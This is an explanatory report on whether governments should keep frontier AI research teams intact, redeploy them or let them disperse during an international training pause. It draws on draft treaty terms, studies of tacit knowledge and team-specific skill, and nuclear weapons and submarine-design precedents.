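# Keeping frontier AI teams together or letting them disperse during a training pause

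## What a training pause would mean for the people who train AI models

A training pause is an agreed halt to training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set scale or capability, usually with existing models still in use. Much of the debate concerns hardware, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But a pause would also take away the main work of several thousand researchers and engineers. Governments could pay employers to keep them together, let them find other jobs, or try to track them individually. No international halt is in force, so no government has yet faced this choice. The evidence comes from draft treaties, research on how teams work and forget, employment law, and earlier efforts to manage weapons scientists.

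Frontier teams are groups of researchers and engineers who together can train a model at or near the most capable level.

### The work of a frontier team

A large language model is a network with billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, a large cluster of chips processes an enormous body of data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. In post-training, engineers refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers measure the size of both stages by the number of arithmetic steps the chips perform, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

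Most of the human work happens outside the training run itself. Team members choose the network's design, select and clean data, write the code that splits one computation over thousands of chips, and test ideas, often starting small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a count by Barnett in which around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Many ideas that do well at that size fail at a larger one, so a team also needs larger experiments and people who can tell which small results justify a big experiment.

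AI agents now do a good part of the routine work in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and reports that the company's systems can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is OpenAI's account of its own work, but if it is about right, judgement about what to try is increasingly the scarce thing a frontier team contributes.

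### What one draft agreement would stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, drafted the articles of a possible treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can do so safely, which they think could take decades. They concede that the political will is missing and offer their numbers as best guesses.

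The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the parties would ban training outright.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, roughly a week's work for sixteen H100s, anyone could train without asking.

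A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training. It covers any further training of models that predate the agreement, because developers could otherwise keep improving them.

Under these limits, a frontier team could not lawfully repeat its last project. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the cap.

A cap on computation would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which could continue under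 monitoring, and a prohibited class. The ban also covers funding, supervising, teaching and publishing prohibited research, so a researcher who left a company for a university could not continue the same work there by teaching or publishing it.

Many jobs would survive. Scher notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving existing models to customers, though they could no longer do frontier capabilities research. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. It also allows exemptions, some above the training cap, for activities such as safety evaluations and self-driving vehicles. Some occupations, however, would include both permitted and prohibited work. An engineer who keeps the servers running for an existing model is plainly doing permitted work, but one who invents a better algorithm for running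 it may not be, because the commentary counts advances in running models as algorithmic progress.

Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level once governments made the work a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. Even at 10 per cent, most of today's capabilities researchers would lose their current occupation.

Several bodies would oversee compliance. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would maintain the definitions and the list of approved techniques, and coordinate monitoring. Each country would also run a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas and to penalise violators. Checks on people could include interviews, monitoring of employment status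 and resident auditors. The articles on research govern what people may work on, but they do not require employers to keep teams together or dissolve them. According to the commentary, technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement".

### How many people matter

The number of people a government should care about during a training pause depends on how much skill it uses as the threshold. Scher and colleagues' estimates range from hundreds to tens of millions.

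| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | One laboratory head's remark in an interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, then a large allowance for other companies |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total company headcounts |
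| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of online platforms and students of an online course |

The two smallest figures are the most relevant to frontier teams, and both are rough estimates. Scher and colleagues reached the 5,000 figure by adding up the people credited on GPT-5 (470), Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559) and three Chinese models (544 between them). They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to account for companies that do not publish enough detail, including Anthropic and xAI. Google's list is almost seven times as long as the shortest Chinese one, which may reflect differences in how developers give credit as much as differences in team size.

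There is less evidence for the estimate of "hundreds". David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is an experienced manager's opinion about whom to trust, and nobody has published a census to compare it with. Scher returned to the question in 2026 and considered tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development.

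Newer industry totals are lacking, but Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 makes it possible to estimate one company's headcount. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives its revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion, and *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives $17 billion for the third quarter. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports annual revenue per employee of $6.6 million at the end of that quarter. Dividing the nine months' revenue by that ratio gives about 5,000 people, and including the missing quarter would raise the total somewhat. This inferred total covers every role from research to sales, and the ratio uses the last annual headcount, which may be out of date for a fast-growing company.

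Anthropic has grown fast. In about 2023, Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, put Anthropic's staff at 300, up from 85 at the start of that year, and OpenAI's at 770. If one company now employs roughly as many people as the 2025 draft counted as technical staff across all the top companies, then 5,000 is probably too low for the industry. But that company's headcount doesn't show how many of its employees could help train a frontier model.

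However, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If human specialists are no longer the main source of progress, counting them won't be a good way to measure who could break a pause.

### Breakout time and restart time

In a training pause, breakout time is the time a violator would need to get from what the pause permits to a dangerous capability. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Negotiators set the limits so that if Iran abandoned them, it would still need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, giving other governments that year to notice and respond.

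Breakout time for uranium depends mainly on the number and quality of centrifuges and the existing stockpile, while for AI it depends on chips, existing models, known methods, and people who can put them together. Scher and colleagues think scrapping the chips and the industry that makes them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose to leave the chips in use under monitoring because existing AI services are valuable. That makes the people matter more, because a government that decided to cheat would already have chips and models within its borders, and its speed would depend partly on whether it also had a working team.

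The nuclear comparison is imperfect because today's AI models already help researchers build the next ones, while having half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium doesn't speed up production of the other half. Estimates of breakout time for AI are therefore likely to be much less certain than the one-year figure for Iran.

Restart time is how long a team needs, once governments allow training again, to return to its previous level of performance, whether or not that level is dangerous. It matters even under the very strict draft by Scher and colleagues, which lists a development project under global monitoring among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. Such a project would need experienced staff.

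Keeping a team together can shorten both restart time and breakout time. Suppose that 150 people trained a frontier model together before a pause and still share an employer and an office three years later. They can begin preparing a new run almost at once if governments lift the ban, and just as quickly if their own government withdraws from the agreement or secretly orders them back to work. Breaking up the team would probably lengthen both intervals. But breakout time applies to whoever cheats, which may not be the original team. A former member who joins a covert project abroad (forbidden AI development hidden from the inspectors) could shorten that project's breakout time while the old team's restart time grows.

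### Three conditions for a team during a pause

A team is idle and intact if its members keep their employer, pay and working ties but have no training work to do. It is intact on other work if its members move together to something the pause permits, such as serving existing models, running safety evaluations or building a medical application. It is dispersed if its members move to different employers, fields or countries. Actual teams would often be in a mixture of these states. For example, a company's data-centre engineers might have plenty to do while its pre-training researchers had little work and began talking to recruiters.

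Members of an intact team are known and share one employer, so inspectors can find them, interview them and notice when somebody leaves. But the team could also resume training soon after receiving chips and an order to start, whether or not the order was lawful. Dispersing the team removes that ready capacity and some of the skill its members had only as a group, which would slow both a lawful restart and a violation by the team's own government. The individuals still have their knowledge, and some may take it to employers or countries where inspectors have much less access.

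## What a team knows, and how fast that knowledge is lost

How much a government gains by keeping a frontier team together, or by breaking one up, depends on where the team's knowledge is. Some of it is in the heads of individuals. Some exists only in their working relationships. For example, an engineer knows whose warning about a failing training run to take seriously, and the two can settle questions much faster than strangers could. The rest is in documents, code and experiment logs, and in AI systems, which can now do part of the research themselves.

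| Where the know-how sits | Team stays together but idle | Team disperses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Skills fade without practice, and some people retire | Skills fade too, unless the new job uses them; people take what remains with them |
| Working ties | Mostly survive while the same people stay | Mostly break, except among colleagues who move together |
| Documents and code | Survive, but go stale if nobody runs or updates them | Stay with the employer, where fewer people can interpret them |
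| AI systems | Keep their abilities; the team can use them if the rules allow | Keep their abilities; leavers lose access to the employer's private models |

The evidence on people and working ties is decent, but none of it comes from AI teams. The row on AI systems is mostly inference.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and have not fully written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied its role in building the bomb. They concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers had nobody to train, nuclear weapons would become uninvented in the limited sense that anyone who wanted them back would have to redo some of the inventing.

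Part of their evidence comes from interviews with American weapons designers, which they describe at length in the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest computers in the world, but they did not trust the programs alone. They thought a prediction pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it, and they relied on experienced colleagues to know which parts of a simulation to believe. One designer tried to write down the whole craft in a classified textbook and gave up. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers, a similarly small group to the "fewer than 150" people whom David Luan would trust to develop a frontier model.

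The designers had a motive for stressing tacit knowledge. Many weapons scientists were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and their case was stronger if design skills would be lost without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, but reply that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had an interest in defending their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge.

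Evidence from copied bombs relies less on what designers said about themselves. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, because it had to repeat the calculations and experiments and build an industry to make the parts.

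Britain's experience is closer to that of a scattered team. More than twenty British scientists had worked across many divisions of Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. After the war they helped write a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Their attempt to copy the bomb took five years. An early plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff across all of Britain's atomic research, but by 1952 the weapons work alone employed more than 1,000.

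A group of former colleagues can know a great deal and still lack what the missing members knew. Former staff of an AI company would probably have similar gaps, since few people work on every part of a training run. Outsiders tend to underestimate how hard this sort of work is, and so do some insiders. In a 1995 summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

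However, we can't estimate a restart time for AI from these histories, and MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against drawing any figure in months or years from them. Almost every country that built a bomb also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more effort than the design, whereas the chips would already exist during a training pause. A later team also benefits from knowing that the task is possible. Of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than it had.

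A well-known counter-example is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s to see whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from unclassified information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory picked three newly qualified physicists because they knew nothing about weapons. They submitted a design after three years of part-time work, but it was only on paper, and most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came in manufacture. Training an AI model falls somewhere between designing a bomb and manufacturing one. A team with the code and a working cluster has nothing to manufacture, but it still has to get thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

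### What documents leave out

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and later dismantled the production plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, planned to make it again for the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

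Engineers rebuilt the process from the records that existed. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article by the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that the new process gave a purer material. The warhead turned out to need the impurity, so NNSA had to revise the process to put it back. The first refurbished W76 arrived in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on stand-by.

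NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. Its official answers, which appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), accept only that retirements complicated building a new production line. The Center itself blamed terrible management and saw no proof that expertise was lacking. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that people had used the lost skill to argue for designing new warheads, so some of those who stressed the loss had an interest in doing so.

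GAO's findings give the critics considerable support. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning the process but opened the new plant about a year late, which left only about one year. Because other programmes had priority for funding, NNSA also cut work at a small pilot plant where engineers could have found problems earlier. GAO noted that the plant's delay was almost exactly as long as the whole programme's.

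Bad management probably explains much of the lost year, but it doesn't explain the impurity. The records described the process as their writers understood it, and the writers may not have known that the impurity mattered. If so, the old staff would have been useful mainly because they would have kept doing things the old way. MacKenzie quotes a weapons specialist who makes the general point that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication."

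AI teams have better records than this. A person has to carry out the instructions in a production manual, but a computer can run code directly. If a team archives its code, data, settings and logs, and keeps the same chips, it should be able to repeat an old training run fairly closely. Scher also expects AI researchers to leave written records, because they benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. Archives preserve less well why the team chose one setting over another, which alternatives it tried in a hurry and dropped, and what a failing run looks like in its first hour.

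Those reasons matter most to a team that wants to build something better than its last model. Small experiments can mislead, so someone who has watched ideas fail at full scale knows things that a newcomer could check only with expensive training runs, which would be illegal during a pause that caps training. However, some of the most valuable secrets are small. Scher says this makes algorithmic secrets hard to protect, and a departing researcher can remember one without taking any documents.

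### What exists only between colleagues

Share analysts at investment banks study companies and advise clients on which stocks to buy. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star from outside, the star's performance fell steeply, even though this looks like a job that a talented person could do anywhere. The group the star joined also worked less well.

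Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that when stars changed firms, their performance fell immediately, on average, and stayed lower for at least five years. The type of move made a large difference. The decline was worst for stars who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Those who moved to an equally capable firm did worse for two years. Stars who brought teammates with them or moved to a better firm showed no significant decline.

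This suggests that dispersal during a training pause would reduce what people can do mainly if they leave one by one. But the analysts chose their moves. A bank that hires a whole group may pick an unusually strong one, and an analyst who leaves alone may already be unhappy or past their best. Either would make the benefit of moving together look larger than it is.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying partnerships that ended because one partner died. Using American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012, they identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They paired each with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had filed the same number of patent applications. Then they compared what happened to the two groups' co-inventors, 14,150 people who had lost a colleague and 13,350 who had not.

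Eight years after a co-inventor's death, the surviving inventors earned about 4 per cent less than the comparison group. Their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 15 per cent. Jaravel and colleagues also looked at coworkers who had never invented anything with the person who died, and concluded that disruption of the firm did not explain the loss. The effect was larger where two people had collaborated intensively, and most of the lost inventions were ones they would have made together. Partnerships also became more valuable as the partners completed more projects, which fits better with their having learned to work together than with their having been a lucky match from the start.

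That last finding affects how quickly a team could restart. If good working ties come from shared projects, newly assembled colleagues need projects before they work well together, and a pause would forbid the most relevant ones. If the ties came instead from luck in matching people, a government could restore a scattered team by reuniting its members.

The damage from dispersing a frontier team could be larger or smaller than 15 per cent. Dispersal breaks many ties at once, which could do more damage than a single death. But it is also reversible, since former colleagues can still talk and may reunite when the pause ends. Jaravel and colleagues found that valuable partnerships often crossed the boundaries between firms, so two researchers at different companies might keep collaborating on permitted work. Patents are also a poor stand-in for frontier models, which need far larger teams than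 most inventions.

The way a team breaks up affects how much of its ability survives. A team of 150 people contains 11,175 possible pairs. If its members scatter at random among ten employers, fifteen to each, about 9 per cent of those pairs will still share an employer. If they leave in ten groups of fifteen close collaborators, the share is the same, but it includes most of the pairs who worked together every day. A government that counted only departures from the company would see no difference between these outcomes, though the second would preserve much more of what the team could do.

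### How quickly experience drains away

Economists have measured forgetting mostly in factories, where they can count the hours of labour that go into each ship or aircraft. Their usual model treats experience as a stock that leaks. If production stops altogether, the stock after *t* months is

K(t) = K(0) × r^t

where K(0) is the experience the organisation had when work stopped and *r* is the share it keeps each month. While production continues, new experience tops up the stock, so the leak is hard to see until output falls.

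Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and their work is the usual source for an *r* of about 0.75. Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, where forgetting was slower, with an *r* of about 0.96. Thompson (2007) went back to the wartime shipyards and estimated much less forgetting than Argote and her colleagues had. The first two rates lead to very different pauses:

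| Time since work stopped | Experience left if r = 0.75 | Experience left if r = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 78% |
| 1 year | 3% | 61% |
| 3 years | Less than 0.01% | 23% |

Half the experience is gone in about ten weeks at the faster rate and in seventeen months at the slower one. The faster rate is hard to believe over a long stop, since it would leave a shipyard with almost none of its experience after three years. Thompson's lower estimate of forgetting in the same industry is another reason to lean towards the slower rate.

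An organisation that loses experience also loses a smaller proportion of its ability. Suppose that each doubling of accumulated experience cuts the labour needed per unit by 20 per cent, a typical textbook figure for manufacturing. A plant that kept 61 per cent of its experience would then need about 17 per cent more labour per unit when it reopened. One that kept 3 per cent would need about three times as much labour as before, but it could still do the work, more slowly and at greater expense.

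None of these studies measured researchers, and factory output is a weak guide to what they would lose. A shipyard builds nearly the same ship each time, so hours per ship is a sensible measure of skill. A frontier team's job is to do things it has not done before, and there is no comparable unit to count. Wartime yards also hired many inexperienced workers and lost many of them, so some of what looks like forgetting may be people leaving. An intact AI team would lose fewer people, and its code would preserve some of what it had learned, whereas a welder's lessons are held as manual skill. Both differences suggest that an AI team would lose knowledge more slowly. But AI methods change quickly, so the team's knowledge could lose its value while people still remember it, which suggests faster loss.

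### Whether an intact team keeps its skill

The case for keeping teams together assumes that they stay good at the job. Staying together would preserve most of a team's working ties, but its members would still get out of practice. The weapons designers in MacKenzie's account built their judgement through constant contact with simulations, production and test results, and passed it on by working beside younger colleagues. A frontier team with no training runs would have little to practise on and little to show new recruits. American weapons laboratories had the same problem after nuclear testing ended. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes an NNSA head who said the remaining designers with full experience would fit in one bus.

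Fogbank is a warning that an organisation can lose knowledge even if it never breaks up. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which made Fogbank, stayed open under the same government programme, but the knowledge was lost as people retired. The new Fogbank building was also Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in thirty years, and GAO found that the lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety rules made problems more likely. An earlier NNSA review of another warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

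Ordinary staff turnover would weaken a team too. If a tenth of its members left each year, at random, 73 per cent of the original members would remain after three years, but only about 53 per cent of the original working pairs, because a pair is lost when either person leaves. Retention pay could slow this, but it can't stop people from falling ill, retiring or losing interest in a job spent waiting for training to resume.

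The tools, materials and rules a team works with also change. Kosyakov (2023), in *A Farewell to Particles*, a memoir-like essay by a physicist at Russia's Sarov weapons laboratory, argues that nobody can now reproduce nuclear weapons from half a century ago, because metallurgy, machining, welding and chemistry have changed and health and environmental rules forbid some of the old processes. This is one insider's view, and he uses it to argue for occasional nuclear tests. Software engineers face a similar problem, though, since code that ran perfectly three years ago may need new chips, new drivers and new versions of every library it depends on.

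How badly this would hurt an idle AI team depends on the terms of the pause. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training, so a team that came back after three years would find the field nearly unchanged. A narrower pause that capped only the size of training runs would let methods keep improving. If they improved threefold each year, as the draft assumes, a given capability would need only one twenty-seventh as much computation after three years. A team that had been idle for those years would have a lot to learn, and some of what it knew from experience would concern techniques that nobody used any more.

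An idle team would probably still restart faster than a newly assembled one. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and colleagues who have kept in touch already know whom to ask. But the idle team's advantage would shrink each year, so a government that paid to keep a team ready for three years would get less for its money in the third year than in the first.

### When AI systems do the research

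Scher thinks most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until AI models become capable enough at the work. After that, "only compute is needed". A model's abilities don't fade with disuse or disappear when staff leave, and anyone who holds its parameters can make as many copies as the available chips can run. Breaking up a human team would then do little to slow a violator who had a capable model and a hidden data centre.

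The 2026 evidence suggests that AI development has moved a good part of the way toward automating research. OpenAI's account of agents working under human direction fits Scher's description of companies that are automating their researchers' work but still need the researchers. Neither source gives a percentage for how much of the research AI systems do.

A percentage would be easy to misread in any case. For example, a project might take an experienced team 100 weeks and novices 300. If AI systems do 90% of the work in one week, the rest, which requires human judgement, takes the experienced team ten more weeks and the novices 30, for totals of 11 and 31 weeks. The novices still take almost three times as long, so know-how matters nearly as much as before in relative terms. But the gap has fallen from 200 weeks to 20, which leaves inspectors much less time to notice a violation and respond.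 The gap disappears if AI systems can also do the last tenth of the work.

The benefit of dispersing teams therefore shrinks well before AI systems can do everything. The harm shrinks too, because a lawful project could restart sooner with people who had never worked together. AI systems could help newcomers understand old code and experiment logs, but they couldn't recover a fact that nobody had recorded. Somebody would have to run the experiments again to find it, as with the Fogbank impurity.

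The need for experiments is also the main reason to doubt how much faster research would go. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier AI research, and that earlier studies disagree. A violator with few chips could copy a capable model thousands of times to work as AI researchers. This would let the violator move quickly if skilled labour is the main obstacle, but if computing power is, the copies would spend most of their time waiting for results.

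Scher's list of possible checks includes allowing monitored chips to run only approved models and screening what people ask those models to do. Under such rules, an intact team at a declared company would depend more on its own people during the pause, because it could no longer hand restricted research to its AI systems. A covert project would not follow the rules. If it obtained a capable model and enough unmonitored chips, it would need experienced people less than the law-abiding teams did. Some smaller models can run on consumer hardware that inspectors are very unlikely to find.

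## Keeping a team together on permitted work

An intact team loses skill mainly through lack of practice, so a government that wants to keep one together has to decide what its members will do during the pause. It could pay them to wait, or it could move the whole team to permitted work. Moving the team costs the public less if the new work earns money.

Redeployment could also strengthen a team's working ties during a pause, if these grow through shared projects, as Jaravel and colleagues found among inventors. An idle team could at best keep the ties it already had.

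Individual skills are a different matter, because they stay fresh only where the permitted work overlaps with the forbidden work. No one has measured this for AI, but the tasks themselves suggest a rough pattern:

| Permitted work | Skills that stay in practice | Skills that fade |
|---|---|---|
| Serving existing models to customers | Running large clusters, finding faults, writing efficient code | Choosing the design and data for a new model |
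| Safety evaluations | Measuring what a model can do, building test tasks | Running long training jobs |
| Small specialised models, such as medical ones | Most of the training process, at small scale | Judging which ideas will work at full scale |
| Alignment research that involves training | Designing rewards, reinforcement learning, diagnosing bad runs | Pre-training at full scale |

Restarting training requires all of these skills at once. A team that had spent three years serving models might have its cluster running within days but take months to relearn how to choose what to train.

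### Weapons designers under the test bans

The United States has kept nuclear weapons designers employed through two halts to testing and one partial ban. These are the closest precedents for moving a frontier AI team to permitted work.

The first halt began in November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a treaty. They had signed no agreement to stop, and no inspectors checked that they had. American designers stayed at Los Alamos and Livermore and worked on calculations, nuclear rockets and reactors, and existing warheads. Some of this work came very close to nuclear testing. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments to learn whether certain warheads could go off by accident. Each experiment set off a weapon's chemical explosive with so little nuclear material inside that the nuclear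 reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. President Eisenhower's administration decided that these experiments did not count as tests.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had plainly prepared while the moratorium was in force. The United States held a small underground test in mid-September but didn't begin a new series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962. Part of that delay was political, since President Kennedy hesitated for months before approving the series.

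Kennedy drew a lesson about staff from this in a March 1962 broadcast. He said his government had studied returning to a moratorium while keeping its laboratories ready to test, and "found it impossible of execution", because top scientists would not go on concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. Kennedy had just seen a moratorium fail when he made this argument against paying scientists to wait, but he was also justifying a decision to resume testing.

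The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 got round the problem by leaving the designers something to do. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, made their support conditional on four safeguards, and Kennedy promised these to the Senate in writing before it voted:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
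- modern laboratories with research programmes that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources"
- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly if the treaty collapsed
- better means of detecting other countries' tests.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The laboratories stayed busy, and most of the roughly 1,050 American tests took place after the treaty came into force. The safeguards therefore offer little evidence about preserving a skill without practice. They more closely resemble what would happen under a narrow training pause that capped the size of runs but let teams keep training smaller models.

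Keeping weapons scientists together became harder after September 1992, when the United States carried out an underground nuclear test and then stopped testing. Congress had imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended. In 1993 Congress also told the government to set up what became the stockpile stewardship programme. The programme replaced explosions with computer simulation, giant lasers, X-ray machines, and "subcritical" experiments, which use plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. When Clinton backed a complete ban on tests in 1995, he attached new safeguards. These repeated the 1963 promise about attracting and retaining scientists almost word for word and added a commitment to keep a basic ability to resume testing. At the time, the government wanted to be able to test again within two to three years.

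Stewardship worked well for maintaining old weapons. Year after year, the laboratory directors reported that they did not need explosive tests to vouch for the stockpile. Stewardship did less to preserve design skills, because scientists who spend their careers explaining how an ageing warhead behaves are not practising how to create a new one. In 2015 Congress set up a separate programme to exercise the full range of design skills and pass them to younger staff, evidently because it thought more than two decades of well-funded related work had not been enough. The programme's supporters included people who wanted new warheads, so the decision isn't neutral evidence that the skills had faded.

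### How a retained team looks to other governments

American officials retained these scientists openly, and said that being able to restart was one of the reasons. This reassured senators who feared that the Soviet Union would cheat again, but to other countries it could look like preparation to restart. During the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, India objected that the text banned explosions but let the nuclear powers go on refining their weapons in laboratories. India had other reasons for refusing to sign, including the lack of a timetable for disarmament, but the American programme made this objection easy to argue.

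Permitted work that resembles banned work also causes false alarms. In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test after they saw activity at its Arctic test site and seismometers recorded a tremor in the region. The tremor turned out to be an earthquake under the Kara Sea. Russia had been using the site for permitted experiments, much as the United States was using its own in Nevada.

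One argument for still retaining teams is that if each government knows the other could resume quickly, neither gains much by breaking the pause first. But this works only if the two are about equally ready. In 1961 one side had quietly prepared and gained months over the other. A lead of months could matter more in AI, where each model helps to build the next.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect, and developed by private companies. Private development makes redeployment easier, because an AI company already has customers for permitted services, whereas a weapons laboratory had to invent substitute work and ask Congress to fund it. But AI's generality makes permitted work harder to define. The line between improving a medical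 model and improving a general one is less sharp than the physical definition that separates a subcritical experiment from a test.

Hatz also recounts an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A training pause could meet the same objection if one country entered it with several intact frontier teams on comfortable stipends and another had few people to retain.

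### Submarine designers between orders

Navies face a commercial version of the same choice. A country may design a new class of nuclear submarine only once every fifteen or twenty years, and the designers have little to do in between. By the mid-2000s the United States had nearly finished designing its Virginia class and, for the first time in about half a century, was not designing a successor.

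The US Navy asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how to manage a gap in submarine design work. *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (Schank et al., 2007) compared several options. The shipyards could let staff numbers fall to match the work and hire again later, or keep more designers than they needed. RAND found that some surplus was worth paying for, because rebuilding would mean recruitment and training costs, lower productivity, and a greater risk of delay. It recommended either keeping staff above current demand or starting the next design early and stretching it out so that fewer people worked on it for longer.

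Keeping even a small core of a team can make restarting much faster because newcomers learn from experienced colleagues. Suppose each experienced designer can train one newcomer a year, so the team can at most double each year. A core of 250 would then grow to 1,000 in two years, but a core of 30 would take about five. The same reasoning would apply to a frontier AI team whose skills are partly tacit, although AI systems might help newcomers learn faster.

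Britain kept no such core of submarine designers, and its Astute programme suffered as a result. It had designed its previous class, Vanguard, in the 1980s and did not order Astute until 1997. By then the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had shed more than half its workforce, and many experienced designers had gone. The yard then had to design a new submarine with unfamiliar computer software. By 2003 it was in enough trouble that the Ministry of Defence brought in designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. In 2009 a House of Commons committee reported that the programme was 57 months behind schedule and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget.

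In a later study of the lessons from Astute, Schank and colleagues blamed the ministry as well as the gap. The ministry had handed much of its responsibility for the design to the contractor while cutting its own technical staff. As with Fogbank, lost skill and poor management made each other worse, and nobody can say how much of the £1.35 billion a retained design team would have saved. But the rescue shows that a country can borrow a core team from an ally that kept one. During a training pause, a government that had let its own team scatter might do the same.

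RAND's calculation doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a navy counts every month of delay to its next submarine as a loss, while governments that agree to a training pause may welcome a slow restart. A government that expected to resume soon would see surplus staff as insurance, but one that feared a breakout would see them as a hazard.

### What AI companies did with their staff in 2026

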